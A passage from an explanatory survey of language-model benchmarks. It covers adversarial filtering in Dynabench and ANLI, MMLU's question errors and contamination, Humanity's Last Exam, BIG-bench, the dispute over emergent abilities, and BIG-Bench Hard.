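4. **Disincentives for bias.** A benchmark should not reward harmful social biases. SuperGLUE required entrants to run its gender-bias test, but most papers that reported SuperGLUE scores left out the result.

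Choosing examples that a model fails makes a test harder, which helps with the third criterion but does little for the others. Bowman and Dahl call this approach adversarial filtering, whether people write the examples or an algorithm picks them from existing data, and they raise two main problems with it.

One is that a new model can do well by making different mistakes from the reference model, without making fewer. Suppose two models each mislabel 100 of 1,000 ordinary examples and have 40 of those errors in common. A test made of the first model's 100 errors gives the first model 0% and the second 60%, although they are equally good. A third model that mislabels 150 of the 1,000 examples, but only 20 of the same ones, scores 80%. In general,

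score on the filtered test = 1 − (errors shared with the reference model) / (errors of the reference model)

so any mistake that the reference model did not make costs nothing. Bowman and Dahl worried that researchers would have a reason to build models that are merely different, for instance by avoiding the text on which the reference model was pretrained.

The other problem is coverage. If the reference model handles negation well, few examples of negation get into the test, and a new model that is bad at negation loses few points.

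ANLI's results fit the first complaint. RoBERTa beat XLNet on SNLI and MNLI, and by six points on round 1, where workers tried to fool BERT. On rounds 2 and 3, where workers tried to fool RoBERTa, XLNet led by 1.8 and 3.9 points. Those leads are small for tests of about 1,000 examples, but they are in the direction Bowman and Dahl would predict.

### The replies

Kiela and colleagues acknowledged several of these risks. To keep a test from depending on one model's weaknesses, they proposed using several models with different designs, and their fourth entailment round used two. To maintain coverage, they recommended also scoring models on every earlier round and on good fixed tests, as software engineers keep old tests when they write new ones. That is a reasonable answer to the negation example only if the older tests include negation.

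The Dynabench paper had no full answer to how well its questions would test models that do not exist yet. It assumed that a varied group of good models would have roughly the same weaknesses as later models, but admitted there was no guarantee of this. On the difficulty of comparing scores when the questions change, it pointed out that machine-translation contests use new test data every year and researchers cope.

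In a 2022 announcement, MLCommons, an industry consortium that had joined the project, also acknowledged that adversarial data "often represents unusual corner cases" and works best when combined with real-world examples.

### What the experiments found

Phang, Chen, Bowman and colleagues (2021) tested the objection most directly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four datasets with AFLite, an algorithm that trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the examples and removes the examples that most of the classifiers label correctly. They repeated the filtering with each of 18 models as the reference.

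Filtering with stronger reference models produced harder tests. Most models scored 80% to 90% on MNLI before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the choice of reference model changed the ranking. No model rose on the test filtered with its own pretrained version, and all but the weakest, which were already at the bottom, dropped several places. Filtering with stronger models also left more examples on which the original annotators had disagreed, which conflicts with Bowman and Dahl's second criterion.

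Some of the reshuffling is unsurprising, because a few answers can change a model's rank when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%. On two datasets of common-sense questions, where scores stayed further above chance, the better models still tended to rank higher. AFLite also selects from existing data, while Dynabench asks people for new examples, and there is less evidence on human-written tests. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large scored well below chance on rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI, when most other models were near chance, but they drew no firm conclusion because they had only two reference models.

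Other experiments tested whether adversarial examples make better training data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied set of ordinary tests.

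Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that earlier studies had stopped too soon. They ran 20 rounds of data collection on ten passages, with hypotheses written without a model, against a model that never changed, or against a model retrained after every round. Each method produced 11,000 hypotheses. The test was about 1,000 examples that researchers had written without any model. Training on the data written without a model gave the best results for the first four rounds, but by round 20, training on the data written against the retrained model led to 26% fewer errors. The adversarial examples were also more varied, which counts against the worry about narrow coverage, at least over many rounds. However, ten passages is a small sample, and data that works well for training may not make a good test.

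Progress over many rounds is not guaranteed either. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, 2022) proved that when data collection and training simply alternate, models improve at first but can stall after three rounds. A more complicated design guarantees more progress but takes more work. Dynabench's first four tasks had reached only two to four rounds when Kiela and colleagues described them, too few to show which of these results applies at scale.

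### What became of Dynabench and ANLI

By September 2021 Dynabench had produced eight papers and about 400,000 raw examples, according to Facebook AI (2021), which then let anyone set up a task on the platform. MLCommons, best known for its speed tests of AI hardware, later took over development. When it announced its Dynabench working group, it reported more than 1,800 registered users and planned to host contests on dataset quality. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the contest, for language models trained on small amounts of text, ran its leaderboards on Dynabench. The dataset contests and the leaderboards are useful, but neither involves people trying to fool a model.

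ANLI itself has become a fixed test. In November 2026, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) still reported the average over the original three rounds. It gives these accuracies for models that had no training on the tasks:

| Model | RTE (%) | MNLI (%) | ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.6 | 80.7 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.5 | 74.2 | 57.7 |

The best systems of 2019 averaged about 56% after training on ANLI's own examples. ANLI has therefore left models some room to improve for seven years, and it separates these three models by 14 points. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the strongest models of 2026 may score higher. ANLI also seems to offer fewer shortcuts. Deleting the nouns left the models with 36% to 56% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 23% to 26% on ANLI.

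Not all of the remaining gap reflects a lack of understanding. The same three models score well below the 91% that RoBERTa reached on MNLI in 2019, probably because RoBERTa learned the annotators' conventions in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro does best on RTE, which has no separate labels for "neutral" and "contradiction", so it may distinguish the two differently from the annotators. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) treats models as saturated on entailment in ordinary language, and cites earlier work finding that most of their "wrong" answers are on examples where people also disagree.

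### Benchmarks that refresh their questions

Several current benchmarks change their questions regularly, mainly to prevent contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. LiveBench adds new problems each month from recent programming contests, mathematics and other sources. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) lists three more that update monthly or weekly: LiveCodeBench for programming, and ForecastBench and FutureX for predicting events. Chatbot Arena compares models through people's votes on pairs of answers, so it has no maximum score.

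Replacing LiveBench's questions with new ones of equal difficulty would prevent memorization, but scores would still rise as models improved. Dynabench was meant to raise the difficulty automatically, because a better model would answer more of the easy examples correctly and those would be discarded. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, comes closer to Dynabench's approach. According to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), it consists of questions that every tested model had failed at release, which makes it open to Bowman and Dahl's objection.

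Selecting hard questions once does not guarantee that a benchmark will stay hard. SWAG, a 2018 test of common sense filtered in this way, fooled most models when it came out, but BERT soon "solved" it, according to *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021). There is not yet good evidence on whether regularly refreshing the questions delays saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested six possible influences on saturation across 60 benchmarks, but refreshing was not among them. It found that keeping test questions private made little difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

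Refreshing the questions also makes progress harder to measure, since a higher score may only mean that the latest questions were easier. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends keeping a stable set of questions alongside the new ones to tell a better model from an easier test. The stable questions can still leak into training data, and keeping them private makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

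## MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects

In September 2020, the month Dynabench opened, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. They tried a different way to keep a test difficult for models, by asking about things people have to study. The common-sense tests popular at the time covered what almost every child knows, and models were already close to human scores on several of them.

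MMLU has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students gathered them by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination. MMLU tests some subjects at more than one level. "High School Psychology" has questions like those on the Advanced Placement exam for American high school students, and "Professional Psychology" uses practice questions for the psychologist licensing exam.

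MMLU also has no training set, unlike GLUE and SuperGLUE, where systems could learn annotation artifacts from the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that people don't learn a subject from a question bank. Fewer than 5,000 questions from the American multistate bar exam are available, while one legal encyclopedia runs to 164 volumes, so a model has to learn law in pretraining. The researchers also fine-tuned a small RoBERTa model on about 2,000 extra law questions, and it scored 32.8% on Professional Law, where guessing gets 25%. Further pretraining on 1.6 million case summaries raised its score only to 36.1%.

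### How a model takes the test

The prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about the subject. Up to five solved examples follow, then the real question, its four options and the word "Answer:". The model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the scorer takes whichever of A, B, C and D is most probable as the model's answer. Researchers call the test few-shot if the prompt includes solved examples and zero-shot if it doesn't.

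The score is accuracy over all 14,079 test questions, so a subject with many questions counts for more than one with the minimum of 100. GLUE instead gave each task equal weight.

GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, scored 43.9% with five examples and about 37.7% with none. Five examples can teach a model very little about a subject, so most of that gain probably came from showing it what sort of answer to give. Small changes to the input can also affect scores. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model from the same year, lost several points when the researchers removed the marker that closes its input.

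### Language or knowledge

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MMLU measures more than narrow linguistic skill, and called its target "arbitrary real-world text understanding". One of their results suggests that reading is the smaller part of what it measures. Crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%, about nine points better than guessing. Some may not have tried very hard, but similar workers averaged 87.1 on GLUE, so the low MMLU score was mostly due to a lack of schooling.

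Some questions need careful reading. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a "No salesmen" sign, drives up to a house, and is injured by explosives that the owner buried in the driveway. The test-taker must decide whether the salesman can recover damages, which requires following the story and knowing how far the law lets an owner go to keep people out.

MMLU is written in English, but it is better described as a test of knowledge and problem-solving than of language understanding. GPT-3's scores varied widely by subject, which would be odd if the test measured understanding of English. It scored 69% on US Foreign Policy and 26% on College Chemistry. It did better on College Medicine (47.4%) than on Elementary Mathematics (29.9%), and nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. It could recite the rule for the order of arithmetic operations, but it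 completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3. The "language understanding" in MMLU's name mostly comes from GLUE.

### Where the 90% for experts comes from

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy on MMLU at 89.8%, without having a group of experts take the test. They averaged 95th-percentile scores from the real exams behind the questions, such as around 87% for the US medical licensing exams, and used what they call "an educated guess" where they could not find a score.

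SuperGLUE's human baseline is coincidentally also 89.8, but that score came from crowdworkers. The MMLU figure is an estimate for a hypothetical panel with a top candidate for every exam, and no single person could come near it across 57 subjects. Because the estimate is partly guesswork, a model's lead or deficit of a point or two against it means very little.

### From 43.9 to 90

At launch, the three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing, and only the largest, with 175 billion parameters, did much better. UnifiedQA reached 48.9% with 11 billion parameters because its developers had fine-tuned it on other question-answering datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that simply making models larger would solve the test, and they expected written material on specialist subjects to run short.

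Most of the early scores below come from *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022), by Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of MMLU.

| Date | Model | MMLU score (%) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9 | Five examples in the prompt |
| 2020 | UnifiedQA | 48.9 | Fine-tuned on other question sets |
| December 2021 | Gopher, from DeepMind | 60.0 | Examples in the prompt |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla, from DeepMind | 67.5 | Examples in the prompt |
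| October 2022 | Flan-PaLM, from Google | 75.2 | Five examples in the prompt |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, from OpenAI | 86.4 | Five examples in the prompt |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra, from Google | 90.0 | Vote over 32 reasoned attempts |

Gemini Ultra was the first model claimed to beat human experts on MMLU, but the result depended on the prompting method. Google had the model reason through each question 32 times and took the majority answer if enough attempts agreed, or a single direct answer if they did not. With the usual five-example prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. With the 32-attempt method, GPT-4 rose to 87.3%, but Gemini Ultra scored higher. It beat the expert baseline, which was partly guessed, by 0.2 points.

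Majority voting had already had a larger effect on part of the test. According to Steinhardt, Google's mathematical model Minerva scored 63.9% on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects with single answers and 75.0% with majority voting.

By mid-2024 the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between 86% and 88%. In January 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, cited scores above 90% as a reason a harder test was needed.

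### Forecasters who expected slower progress

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group paid for forecasts of the best MMLU score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on Hypermind, a prediction platform, competed for a $5,000 prize pool. They predicted 57.1% for June 2022, but the result was 67.5%, outside the range they had given a 90% chance. The platform limited how wide a range they could enter, which may partly explain why the result fell outside it, but a ten-point error in under a year is still large.

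Steinhardt then published his own forecast for June 2023. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva was about 20 points better than Chinchilla on science and mathematics, which make up 19 of the 57 subjects. A single model with the strengths of both would gain 20.1 × 19/57, or 6.7 points, and reach 74.2% without any new ideas. Allowing for further progress, he put the median at 82%. The Hypermind forecasters predicted 72.5%, which was below his estimate for the combined model.

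GPT-4's accuracy of 86.4% resolved *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, a question on Metaculus, another forecasting site. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt placed this result at the 66th percentile of his own forecast and far outside Hypermind's. He attributed the gain mainly to scale, which Hendrycks and colleagues had doubted would be enough.

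Forecasts for 2024 made in a 2022 tournament were wrong in the same direction. The participants were 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that the experts had given a 25% probability to the MMLU outcome that occurred, and the superforecasters 7.2%. Metaculus users did better, with a median forecast in mid-2022 of a score of 88% for 2024, about what the leading models scored two years later.

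### The audit

As scores approached 90%, the quality of the questions began to matter. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts review 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in all. The experts checked whether each question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the official answer was that option. They traced questions to their original sources where they could.

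More than 9% of the checked questions contained an error. The estimated rate for all of MMLU is lower, 6.49%, because the sample included 100 questions from each subject and the subjects with the highest error rates tend to be small. The higher rate applies to scores averaged by subject instead of by question.

Virology was the worst, with 57 faulty questions out of 100, about a third of them simply carrying the wrong official answer. One recommended sending the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. More than a fifth of the questions were faulty in Logical Fallacies and College Chemistry, and more than a tenth in eight other subjects, including Professional Law and Machine Learning. The causes vary:

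- In College Chemistry, software had split long questions in the wrong place, so that the end of the question became option A and the real option D disappeared.
- A Formal Logic question accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C and rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which mean the same thing.
- An Econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which appears nowhere in the question.
- Professional Law assumes American law without mentioning it.

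Checkers do not always agree on which questions are faulty. Three checkers agreed almost perfectly on Formal Logic and College Chemistry, but only moderately well on Virology (0.67) and Human Sexuality (0.64), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Gema and colleagues also report that removing the faulty questions changes the ranking of models. Their most striking case is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on Virology, which moved from eighth to a four-way tie for first within a group of ten models. They report a rise from 16th to 1st, but the 16th place comes from a leaderboard of more than 50 models. Only 43 Virology questions remained after the audit, and the three models tied for fifth were one correct answer behind the leaders.

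Faulty questions also can't explain why GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43% on Human Sexuality once they were removed. Even if GPT-4 had matched the official answer on every removed question, more than four-fifths of the subject's questions would have to be faulty for its score to fall that far. In the same comparison, one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 37% to 94%. The two sets of scores probably come from runs that differed in some other way, perhaps in how often a model declined to answer questions about sex. The audit is strong evidence that MMLU has many bad questions, but weaker evidence about which models benefit from them.

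### What wrong answers do to the ceiling

Take a model that knows every subject perfectly. It gets the sound questions right, which is 93.5% of the test. On the faulty 6.5% it can only guess what the answer key holds, and if it picks the official letter a quarter of the time it gains another 1.6 points:

93.5 + 6.5 × 0.25 ≈ 95.1

If the ceiling is about 95%, GPT-4o, which scored 88.0% in 2024, had about 7 points left to gain rather than 12, and a model at 92% has about 3. The real ceiling may be somewhat higher, since an unclear question can still have an obvious intended answer.

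The expert figure also needs adjusting, because it comes from real exams, whose answer keys were presumably sound. Experts who score 89.8% on sound questions and guess on the faulty ones would get about 85.6% on MMLU, slightly less than GPT-4 scored in March 2023. By this rough estimate, models reached the expert level nine months before Google's announcement.

### Testing for leaked questions

A model could also score well because it had seen the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues checked for this in 2020 by measuring how predictable GPT-3 found the text of each subject's questions. Memorized questions should be very predictable, so if memorization were raising scores, GPT-3 should have scored higher in the more predictable subjects. Instead, it tended to score lower in them (the correlation was −0.43 with no examples in the prompt and −0.56 with five). They noted that most of the questions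 came from documents that keep the answers on a separate page.

That result covers one model from 2020. MMLU has been public ever since, and later models trained on much more of the web. Gema and colleagues found that on Professional Law and Formal Logic, models matched the official answers at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. They suggest that the models had memorized the answers. This explanation fits Formal Logic better than Professional Law, where a question may be faulty only because it doesn't say that American law applies. A model that assumes it does can reach the official answer without having memorized it.

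*MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence that some models had seen MMLU questions before. When given a question without its options, these models wrote out four options identical to the real ones, which they could not have done if the question were new to them.

Their replacement benchmark has 20,000 multiple-choice questions, selected from 2.7 million found on more than 3,000 websites. To make memorization less useful, they reworded each question, shuffled its options, and half the time replaced one option with "None of the other choices". Half of the questions are public and half are private. If a model ever does much better on the public half, those questions have probably leaked. At launch, models scored nearly the same on both halves.

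| Model | MMLU (%) | MMLU-CF (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 73.4 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.3 | 68.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.3 | 71.6 | 13.7 |
| Phi-4 | 84.8 | 67.8 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.0 | 68.9 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.2 | 63.9 | 11.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4 | 58.2 | 13.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.9 | 52.2 | 16.7 |

Most of each drop in the last column probably comes from harder questions rather than leaked ones. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose harder questions. GPT-4o rated nearly a third of MMLU's questions below 4 on a difficulty scale from 0 to 9, while the new selection was centred on 6. The "None of the other choices" option also makes a question harder for someone who has never seen it, because ruling out three options is more work than recognizing one. And all eight models drop by broadly similar amounts, including Llama 2, which had the lowest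 MMLU score.

Llama 3.3 70B scores 4.3 points higher than Llama 3 70B on MMLU but 0.1 points lower on MMLU-CF. Some of the improvement between the two versions was therefore specific to MMLU, through leaked questions or practice on similar ones. The prompt affects scores on MMLU-CF too. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 56.7% with no examples and 64.8% with five, while GPT-4o gained only 1.5 points.

### MMLU-Pro

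MMLU-Pro came out in June 2024 with about 12,000 questions. It keeps the exam format but has up to ten options instead of four, so guessing scores about 10% rather than 25%. It also favours questions that need reasoning over recall. GPT-4o scored 72.6% at launch, about 15 points below its MMLU score. Zhao and colleagues point out that MMLU-Pro's designers took no steps against contamination.

MMLU-Pro's extra room for improvement lasted about two years. CodeSOTA's *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists the top models at about 91% on MMLU-Pro in 2026 and labels the benchmark "saturating".

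Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, replaced MMLU with MMLU-Pro on its leaderboard of open models in June 2024. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, removed MMLU-Pro from its Intelligence Index in January 2026.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, also helped start its hardest successor, Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety, which he directs, and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, competing for $500,000 in prizes. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions. About three-quarters of all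 the questions require a short exact answer, so guessing rarely helps.

*Humanity's Last Exam* kept a submitted question only if leading models failed it. The remaining questions then went through two rounds of expert review. According to Scale AI's page for the exam, the organizers fixed the set at 2,500 questions in April 2025, after removing reported errors and questions that a web search could easily answer. No model reached 10% at launch.

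Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked as failing. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and the models solve 90% of the other 950. The filter keeps 95 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones, so about a third of the remaining questions are faulty until a reviewer catches them.

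In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the organizers partly replicated the finding. Other experts later reviewed all 2,500 questions, certifying 668 without changes, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong.

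The full test still separated models widely in the spring of 2026. These are Scale AI's results as of 1 May, as listed in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 |
| Muse Spark, from Meta | 40.6 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot | 24.4 | 67 |
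| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5 | 77 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the errors exceeded 70% at launch. The best models had lower errors by May, but GPT-5.4 Pro's gap of 38 points means it was still often confident in wrong answers.

In September 2026 the organizers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% on it, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 71.3%, while the Chinese models Qwen4-Max and MiniMax M4 score about 45%. Because the models are newer and the questions are a selected subset, these scores do not show how much of the rise since May is progress. The subset clearly separates the leaders for now, with first place eight points ahead of second, but the best score is less than 20 points from the maximum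 20 months after the exam came out.

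## BIG-bench and its harder subsets

BIG-bench, short for Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, has many types of task, whereas MMLU covers many subjects with a single type of question. BIG-bench's designers hoped this variety would make it take longer to saturate. In June 2022, 444 authors from 132 institutions released 204 tasks, according to Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022). The name refers to the imitation game, Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass as human in conversation.

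### What the contributors sent in

The organizers accepted tasks that made sense to people, that existing models had not solved and that were "not solvable by memorizing the internet", according to *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In one task, the model must find the chess move that wins the game immediately. In others, it guesses a film's title from a row of emojis or plays a role in a mock trial.

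Contributors could write a task as a list of inputs with the right answers, in the simplest case, or as a program that queries the model, reads its output or the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, and calculates a score. Running every task is slow, so the organizers also chose a smaller set, BIG-bench Lite.

Like MMLU, BIG-bench uses prompts with at most a few solved examples, whereas entrants to GLUE and SuperGLUE fine-tuned a model on each task.

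### The normalised score and the human raters

The tasks use dozens of metrics, so their raw scores do not share a scale. The organizers gave each task one preferred metric, with a low reference score for poor performance and a high one for very good performance, and rescaled the results:

normalised score = 100 × (score − low) / (high − low)

The aggregate is the mean of these normalised scores. It can fall below 0 or rise above 100, since a model can do worse than the low reference or better than the high one.

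On a set of four-option questions about Hindu mythology, the best model got about 76% right and the average person 61%. If chance (25%) is rescaled to 0 and a perfect score to 100, the model's normalised score is 68 and the average person's is 48. Rescaling removes the credit for guessing, which the plain averages of GLUE and SuperGLUE left in.

The human scores came from a team of raters who did the same tasks and could search the internet. The organizers reported both the average rater's score and the best rater's. No model beat the best rater on any task, and on Hindu mythology the best rater got everything right. But according to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023), the best models soon passed the average rater on 65% of the tasks.

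### Larger models and sudden jumps

The organizers tested models ranging from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. Larger models generally did better, but the average rose slowly. On multiple-choice tasks with three examples in the prompt, Google's BIG-G models rose from nearly 33% with a few million parameters to about 42% with more than a hundred billion. Larger models also estimated their own chances of being right more accurately, but they often showed more social bias on ambiguous questions.

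Some tasks behaved differently from the average. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On BIG-bench's arithmetic task, which includes three-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. Scores also jumped on unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

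Flat performance across model sizes can be misleading. On WiC, the SuperGLUE task about word senses, GPT-3 did no better than chance with one example in the prompt, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be at fault. PaLM, with a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance, so a larger model was enough. On dozens of BIG-bench tasks, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models were at chance in 2022.

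### Whether the metric creates the jumps

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has five-digit answers, and a model's chance of getting any one digit right improves steadily with size. If the digits are independent, the chance of getting all five right is the fifth power of the chance of getting one right.

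| Chance of getting each digit right (%) | Average number of wrong digits | Answers entirely right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 70 | 1.5 | 17 |
| 80 | 1.0 | 33 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 59 |

The number of wrong digits falls by the same amount at each step, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small test sets exaggerate the effect, because a model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly will usually score zero on a 100-question test.

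Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but a metric that counts the wrong pieces of each answer improved smoothly on the same outputs. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined the jumps in performance that others had reported on BIG-bench as models got larger. More than 92% appeared under just two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only when the right option has the highest probability. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any jumps. For LaMDA, jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

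Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-bench tasks with jumps in accuracy, they found that small models assigned increasing probability to the right answers while their accuracy stayed flat. But they considered exact-match scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, where answers cannot be partly right. They also could not use the smoother probability measure to predict the model size at which accuracy would jump.

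Other researchers object to the Brier score, where lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models that ignore the question. On four-option questions with evenly spread right answers, a model that is always certain of option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, though neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A smooth curve may therefore show small models becoming less certain without getting better at the task. The paper also reports that jumps remain under continuous metrics once a model's training loss, its error in predicting text, falls below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks where changing the metric did not remove the jump, including modular arithmetic and the phonetic task.

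By November 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen continuous measures change sharply as a single model trains. It remains unclear which jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

Exact match is often the sensible metric, because someone who needs a correct sum gains nothing from four right digits out of five. But whichever side of the dispute is right about the cause, a near-chance score on such a metric is a poor guide to how soon models will solve the task.

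### BIG-Bench Hard

Models had passed the average human rater on most BIG-bench tasks within months, so Mirac Suzgun and colleagues collected the tasks where models still fell short. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists their selection rules. They dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores, or a metric other than multiple choice or exact match. They then dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average rater. The remaining 23 tasks make up BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH.

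Most BBH tasks have 250 questions. Some test language, such as spotting sarcasm or choosing the natural order of adjectives. Others test knowledge of films or sports, or require following a procedure, such as evaluating a logical expression or closing a sequence of brackets.

By construction, the best model in the original results trailed the average rater on all 23 tasks. Before the end of 2022, the same researchers had tried a different prompt. With chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples show the reasoning as well as the answer, *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024) reports these results:

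| Model | Tasks above the average rater | Tasks still below or level |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, from Google | 10 of 23 | 13 |
| Codex, from OpenAI | 17 of 23 | 6 |

PaLM's 10 tasks are the clearer evidence of the prompt's effect, because BIG-bench's organizers had tested that model. Some of Codex's lead may come from the model itself, which was trained on computer code and was not among those they had tested.

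### One task, with and without steps

One BBH task involves people who swap objects. A short version might read: Alice has a red ball, Bob a blue one and Claire a green one. Alice and Bob swap, then Bob and Claire, then Alice and Claire. Which ball does Bob have?

With an answer-only prompt, the model has to produce the letter of the right option straight away. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it first sees three solved questions with the steps written out, and then writes its own:

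| | Alice | Bob | Claire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Red | Blue | Green |
| After Alice and Bob swap | Blue | Red | Green |
| After Bob and Claire swap | Blue | Green | Red |
| After Alice and Claire swap | Red | Green | Blue |

Bob has the green ball. Each row is easy to work out because it depends only on the row above it and one swap. Without the rows, the model has to work through all three swaps before it writes anything.

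Answering a multi-step question without writing out the steps is hard for a language model because it does a fixed amount of computation for each word fragment it writes. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with a given number of sequential steps may need a network with at least that many layers. Writing the steps down gets around this limit because the model can read its earlier results and do more computation on the question.

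The solved examples may help mainly by prompting the model to write out its steps. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* tested prompts with logically invalid reasoning steps and found that they improved BBH scores nearly as much as valid ones. If the model had been learning a method from the examples, the invalid ones should have helped much less.

The answer-only scores therefore depended on the prompt as well as the model, and were a lower limit on what the model could do. The comparison with human raters was also unequal, because the raters could think and search the web while the model had to answer at once. Some of the room for improvement on BBH came from these test conditions rather than from a lack of ability.

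However, in the results that Wei and colleagues collected, chain-of-thought prompting only began to beat ordinary prompting at about 100 billion parameters. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) suggests that it helps most when the model is large, the problem needs several steps, and larger models have hardly improved on the task. The selection rule for BBH favoured tasks of this last kind, so BBH's creators unintentionally picked questions on which chain-of-thought prompting was likely to work well.

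### How BIG-Bench Hard ran out

By February 2025 the latest models scored above 90% on BBH, and developers had stopped including it in their reports on new models, according to Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. They name several weaknesses besides the speed of progress:

- Guessing already scores well. Eight of the 23 tasks have two possible answers, and another five have at most five.
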